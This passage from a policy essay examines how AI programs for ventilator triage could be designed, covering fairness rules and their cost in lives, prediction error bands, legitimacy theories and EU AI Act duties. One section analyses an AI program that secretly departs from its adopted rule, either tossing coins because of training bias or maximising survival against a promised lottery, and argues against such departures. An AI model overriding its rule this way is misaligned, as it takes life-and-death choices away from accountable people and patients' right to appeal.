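| Hard constraint | Ban on the only input that separates the two | 30% | 20% | 50 |
| Weighted objective | 15-point bonus for the patient at 40% | 60% | 0% | 60 |
| Weighted objective | 25-point bonus for the patient at 40% | 0% | 40% | 40 |
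| Guaranteed minimum chance | At least a 20% chance of the ventilator | 48% | 8% | 56 |
| Bands with a lottery inside each | Both patients in one band | 30% | 20% | 50 |
| Clinician override | Doctors reverse ten of the 100 rankings | 54% | 4% | 58 |
| Declining to rank | Order of arrival, unrelated to prognosis | 30% | 20% | 50 |

A hard constraint suits factors that should never be considered, whatever the consequences, such as a patient's wealth. An auditor can check the program's inputs against a list of banned ones. That check is incomplete, because a program can often infer a banned trait from permitted facts, such as a disability from a list of prescriptions. The auditor should also check whether the program ranks patients with the same chance of survival differently depending on whether they have the trait.

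A weighted objective can change allocations abruptly. If the program adds a fixed bonus to the estimated survival chance of the patient with the worse prognosis, the allocation in these pairs stays the same until the bonus reaches 20 points. Above 20, every ventilator goes to the patient with the worse prognosis. The change would be more gradual across a real hospital's patients, whose prognoses vary, but in each pair one patient would still be certain to get the ventilator and the other would have no chance of getting it.

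A designer who wants to avoid that can let the program set the odds of a draw, and give it less credit for each additional percentage point it adds to a patient's chance of living. Suppose the patient at 40% gets the ventilator with probability *r*, and the patient at 60% gets it otherwise. Their chances of living are then 0.4*r* and 0.6(1 − *r*), respectively. The program chooses the *r* that gives the largest total, so *r* depends on what the program adds up.

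| What the program maximises | Chance of the ventilator, patients at 60% and 40% | Expected survivors per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two chances of living | 100% and 0% | 60 |
| The sum of their square roots | 60% and 40% | 52 |
| The sum of their logarithms | 50% and 50% | 50 |
| The lower of the two chances | 40% and 60% | 48 |

Operations researchers call this family of objectives alpha-fairness, after the number that sets how quickly the credit shrinks. By changing that number, a designer can move from the survival-maximising rule to a lottery weighted by prognosis, then to a coin toss, and then towards a lottery that equalises the chance of living. A public body that finds these principles hard to compare could start by deciding how far along this range it is willing to go.

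A guaranteed minimum chance of getting a ventilator is easier to explain to patients, and it is easy to predict how much it lowers expected survival. It would waste ventilators on patients they would hardly help, so a designer would probably restrict the guarantee to patients whose chance of survival is above some threshold.

Letting doctors override the program loses lives if its estimates are right, but can save lives if doctors notice its errors. Suppose the program ranks ten of the 100 pairs the wrong way round, so that 58 people would survive if doctors always followed it. If doctors reverse exactly those ten rankings, 60 people survive, but if they reverse ten correct rankings instead, only 56 do. A hospital should therefore ask doctors to record a reason for each override, and check whether the reasons involve facts the program lacked.

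A program that declines to rank can still show doctors each patient's estimated chance of survival, which keeps a person responsible for the choice.

### Bands as wide as the error

Many people who accept triage by prognosis dislike refusing a patient over a tiny difference. Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, argues that triage should exclude only the patients least likely to survive and make as few distinctions as possible among the rest. This works well when there are almost enough ventilators. Rhodes accepts that a severe shortage calls for stricter exclusions, and with 100 ventilators for 200 patients, a bar high enough to exclude half of them would exclude everyone with a 40% chance of survival. Grouping patients into bands by prognosis, with a lottery inside each band, preserves more of her idea in a severe shortage, but somebody has to decide how wide to make the bands.

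A designer could base the width on the typical size of the program's prediction errors. Suppose patients' true chances of survival vary around an average of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the program's raw estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The program estimates 60% for one patient and 40% for another. Allowing for error, the plausible range is about 21% to 99% for the first patient and 1% to 79% for the second, so the ranges overlap widely.

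With errors this large, most of the gap between the estimates is likely to be noise, and a statistician would move both towards the average. If both the true chances and the errors follow a normal distribution, the corrected estimates keep this share of the distance from the average:

10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2

The corrected estimates are therefore 52% and 48%. Treating the patients as equal and tossing a coin loses two lives per 100 such pairs, compared with ten if the chances really were 60% and 40%. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate programs.

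| Standard deviation of the errors | Corrected estimates | Pairs in which the higher estimate belongs to the patient with the better chance | Lives lost per 100 pairs by tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 58% and 42% | 99% | 8 |
| 10 points | 55% and 45% | 84% | 5 |
| 20 points | 52% and 48% | 62% | 2 |

A hospital should decide whether to toss a coin between two patients by the gap between their corrected survival estimates, rather than by whether the ranges around those estimates overlap. If the corrected estimates are 60% and 40%, tossing a coin loses ten lives per 100 pairs on average, however uncertain each estimate is. If the hospital tosses a coin only when the gap is under five points, it loses at most 2.5 lives per 100 tosses on average.

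Fixed bands also separate patients with nearly equal chances, such as 49% and 51%. A program can instead hold a draw among everyone within five points of the best candidate. But suppose three patients have chances of 54%, 50% and 46%. The draw includes the patient at 50% and excludes the one at 46%, although they are only four points apart. Both would have been included if the patient at 54% had not arrived. Any rule that ignores small gaps and acts on large ones will produce some cases like this. Bands also don't correct errors that all go in one direction. If a score underestimates the chances of everyone in a group, many of them may miss the draw.

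### A procedure for choosing the rule

Before a crisis, a health department and its developers could work through these steps:

1. State the aim. Decide whether to count lives or life-years, over what period, and whether a patient on a ventilator can lose it to someone else.
2. Estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without the resource, and report the error of both estimates. Check them against the hospital's own recent patients, including separate checks for disabled people and ethnic minorities.
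3. Calculate how many expected survivors each proposed principle would give up at several levels of shortage, and which patients would gain or lose.
4. Publish the aim, the inputs, the errors and the costs in language that patients can follow.
5. Have a body that the public can hold to account choose the rule and record its reasons.
6. Log every recommendation, override and draw, and compare the results with the forecasts.
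7. Hear appeals, and set a date for reviewing the rule.

Developers can calculate the figures in the third step, but they have no special authority to decide how many lives are too many.

If the rule is published, a doctor who knows that patients need an 80% chance of survival for priority may record 82% for a patient at 78%. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but patients could not challenge it. A better protection is to compare each doctor's estimates with what happened to their patients. For lotteries, an outside body could generate a sealed list of random numbers in advance, so that nobody at the hospital can repeat a draw until a favoured patient wins.

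The Pittsburgh framework sets a target of completing triage within 90 minutes, which leaves no time for a full hearing. Urgent appeals therefore have to be about facts, such as a test result from the wrong patient or a low consciousness score for someone who could not speak before falling ill. Checking these facts quickly is valuable because an appeal won after a patient has died does not help that patient. Patients' groups should be able to challenge the rule itself before a crisis, and again at each review.

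### What makes the choice legitimate

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how American health insurers could legitimately refuse treatment when people disagreed about what justice required. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons (publicity), and use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing limited care (relevance). They must also hear appeals and revise decisions in light of new evidence, and someone must enforce these three conditions.

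A rule that gave priority to a hospital's donors would fail the relevance condition. A rule of treating the patient with the 60% chance would pass because survival is relevant, and so would tossing a coin, because equal chances are relevant too. Critics can fairly object that the condition doesn't show which of these two rules is just. Daniels and Sabin turned to procedure because people could not agree on principles, so the objection shows a limit of their theory but doesn't refute it.

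The term "fair-minded" is more of a problem, because a panel that assumes fair-minded people accept comparisons of prognosis can dismiss the German disability council's proposal without considering it. Giving disabled people seats on the panel would help, though the other members could still outvote them.

Savulescu's collective reflective equilibrium is more helpful for choosing between rules that pass. It builds on Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Policy-makers gather public views through surveys, interviews or citizens' juries. They then test those views against several moral theories, revise the views or the theories where they clash, and look for a policy that both support. In a choice between saving five sailors and saving one, Savulescu finds that utilitarianism, a veil of ignorance and public opinion all favour saving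 the five.

The philosopher John Harris called it "outrageous in the extreme" to let samples of people's preferences decide who lives. He was criticising the Moral Machine experiment, which collected over 40 million preferences about whom a driverless car should spare. Savulescu agrees that a policy needs moral reasons as well as public support, but replies that moral theory alone cannot settle the policy while philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

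Savulescu's surveys give Harris's worry some force, because respondents also preferred to save people without disabilities. Utilitarianism could support that preference in some cases, since it counts quality of life. Savulescu sees a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration, because they report being as happy as others once they have adapted. But he admits that it is not clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way, and the answer here depends on that choice. Public opinion also varies between countries, so a program sold worldwide could not rely on one survey. Savulescu notes, for example, that people in some East Asian societies do not prefer to save the young.

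Agreement between the theories he uses is also weaker support than it seems, because two of them will nearly always agree about whom to save. Utilitarianism adds up benefits across people, and his version of the veil of ignorance compares a person's average prospects, so both favour the patient at 60% over the patient at 40%. The surveys he describes do not settle whether the public would toss a coin for that pair. A department could use surveys to find objections it had missed, but should then publish which objections it accepted and why, as Daniels and Sabin require.

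### When a program departs from its rule

A health department that adopts a coin toss for the 100 pairs accepts about ten extra deaths, and voters can ask it to explain why. If the department instead adopts the survival-maximising rule, but the program tosses coins anyway because its training biased it towards equal chances, just as many extra people die on average, and nobody with the authority to accept those deaths has done so. It is also wrong for the program to maximise survival when the department has promised a lottery. If it always treats the patient at 60%, about ten more people live, but the patients at 40% never get the chance they were promised.

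There are still reasons to let a program depart from its rule. People who write rules cannot foresee every case. A program might detect that two patients' test results have been swapped, or that a delivery of ventilators is due before either patient will need one. The rule might also be unjust. If a hospital told a nurse to put its donors first, most people would want the nurse to refuse. A program that obeyed every instruction could carry out that policy at every hospital, with no nurse able to resist. And if doctors may overrule the program when it is wrong, it may seem arbitrary to forbid the program from correcting a human mistake.

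A doctor who overrules the program can explain the decision to a colleague or a court and can lose their licence, whereas nobody can discipline a program, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Patients cannot prepare for an unpublished rule or appeal against it.

A well-intentioned departure from the survival-maximising rule may not save more lives. When two patients have estimated survival chances of 60% and 40%, choosing the second saves lives on average only if the ranking is wrong in more than half the cases where the program makes that choice. Hospitals would struggle to check from their own records whether the ranking is wrong that often.

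Both sides could accept a program that stops and calls a person when something looks wrong, instead of making its own choice. If the hospital told it to put donors first, it would decline to rank the patients and record the reason. A patient can die while the program waits for an answer, so the body that adopts the rule should name a doctor who will decide within minutes, and say what happens if nobody responds. That body can also authorise exceptions in advance, such as delaying the choice when more ventilators are about to arrive. A program that used such an exception would still be following its rule. The case for letting the program secretly go beyond these exceptions is weak, even if its moral judgement is usually good, because nobody could tell at the time whether a departure was good or bad.

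### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (*AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies a program that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. It exempts a tool that shows rescuers casualties' locations and temperatures without ranking them. It also excludes from this category software that estimates healing times to manage hospital beds, though a hospital that used those estimates to rank patients for ventilators could probably not rely on that example.

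The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems, so adding a doctor does not change the classification. The European Commission's examples are not final, however. Its companion text, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

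The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, requires systems that are high-risk because of Annex III to comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are products such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, must comply from 2 August 2028.

A triage AI that is also a medical device could fall under both dates. Osborne Clarke thinks the two routes apply in parallel. The Commission's draft is less clear. It places triage systems under Annex III if the medical device route does not apply, which suggests that Annex III is a fallback. The dates are eight months apart, and a cautious developer would plan for the earlier one, December 2027.

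Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If a hospital converted a tool that orders a queue into one that allocates ventilators, that would probably count as a significant change.

The duties include data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration. They concern how developers build and monitor a system, so a program that maximises survival and one that draws lots could both meet them. National law may still prohibit one of these programs. The July regulation also lets hospitals and other users of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital auditing a program could therefore use disability records to check whether it underestimates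 disabled patients' chances, even if the program's rule forbids it to consider disability when ranking patients.
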